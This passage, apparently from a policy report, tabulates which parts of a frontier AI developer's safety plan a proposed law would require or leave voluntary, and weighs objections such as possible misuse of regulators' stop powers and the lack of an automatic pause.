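| | Weaker commitments | Give 60 days' notice unless the regulator waives it |
| | Compliance audit | Admit an auditor chosen by the regulator every year |
| | Emergency basics | Test shutdown controls, check contacts, and hold a yearly exercise with outside responders |
| | Public powers | Let officials reject an inadequate plan and order a temporary stop, subject to appeal |
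| Require the plan to address | Evaluations | Explain the tests, run them before release and extensive internal use, and show officials the results |
| | Capability thresholds | Set them no higher than an agency's maximum |
| | Security of weights | Withstand a minimum set of attackers |
| | Internal deployment | Cover training, testing and use by staff |
| | Emergency response | Set out roles, steps for each kind of incident, and which steps the developer has tested |
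| | Pausing | State the conditions for stopping and restarting |
| | Safety argument | Explain why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Leave voluntary for now | Formal safety case | No required format, and no need for acceptance before release |
| | Automatic pause | No statutory trigger at a fixed level of ability |
| | Private adequacy audit | No duty to hire an assessor to judge the plan's quality |
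| | Particular tests and filters | No required product or method |

The public powers are the most open to dispute. A government could use them to punish a company it dislikes, or refuse to use them against one it favours. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would also object to leaving private adequacy audits voluntary, especially if the regulator has too few experts to do the work itself. The 60-day notice is untested and might discourage developers from making ambitious promises. People who expect dangerous abilities to arrive soon may want an automatic pause written into law now, because it could be too late by the time the thresholds are reliable.
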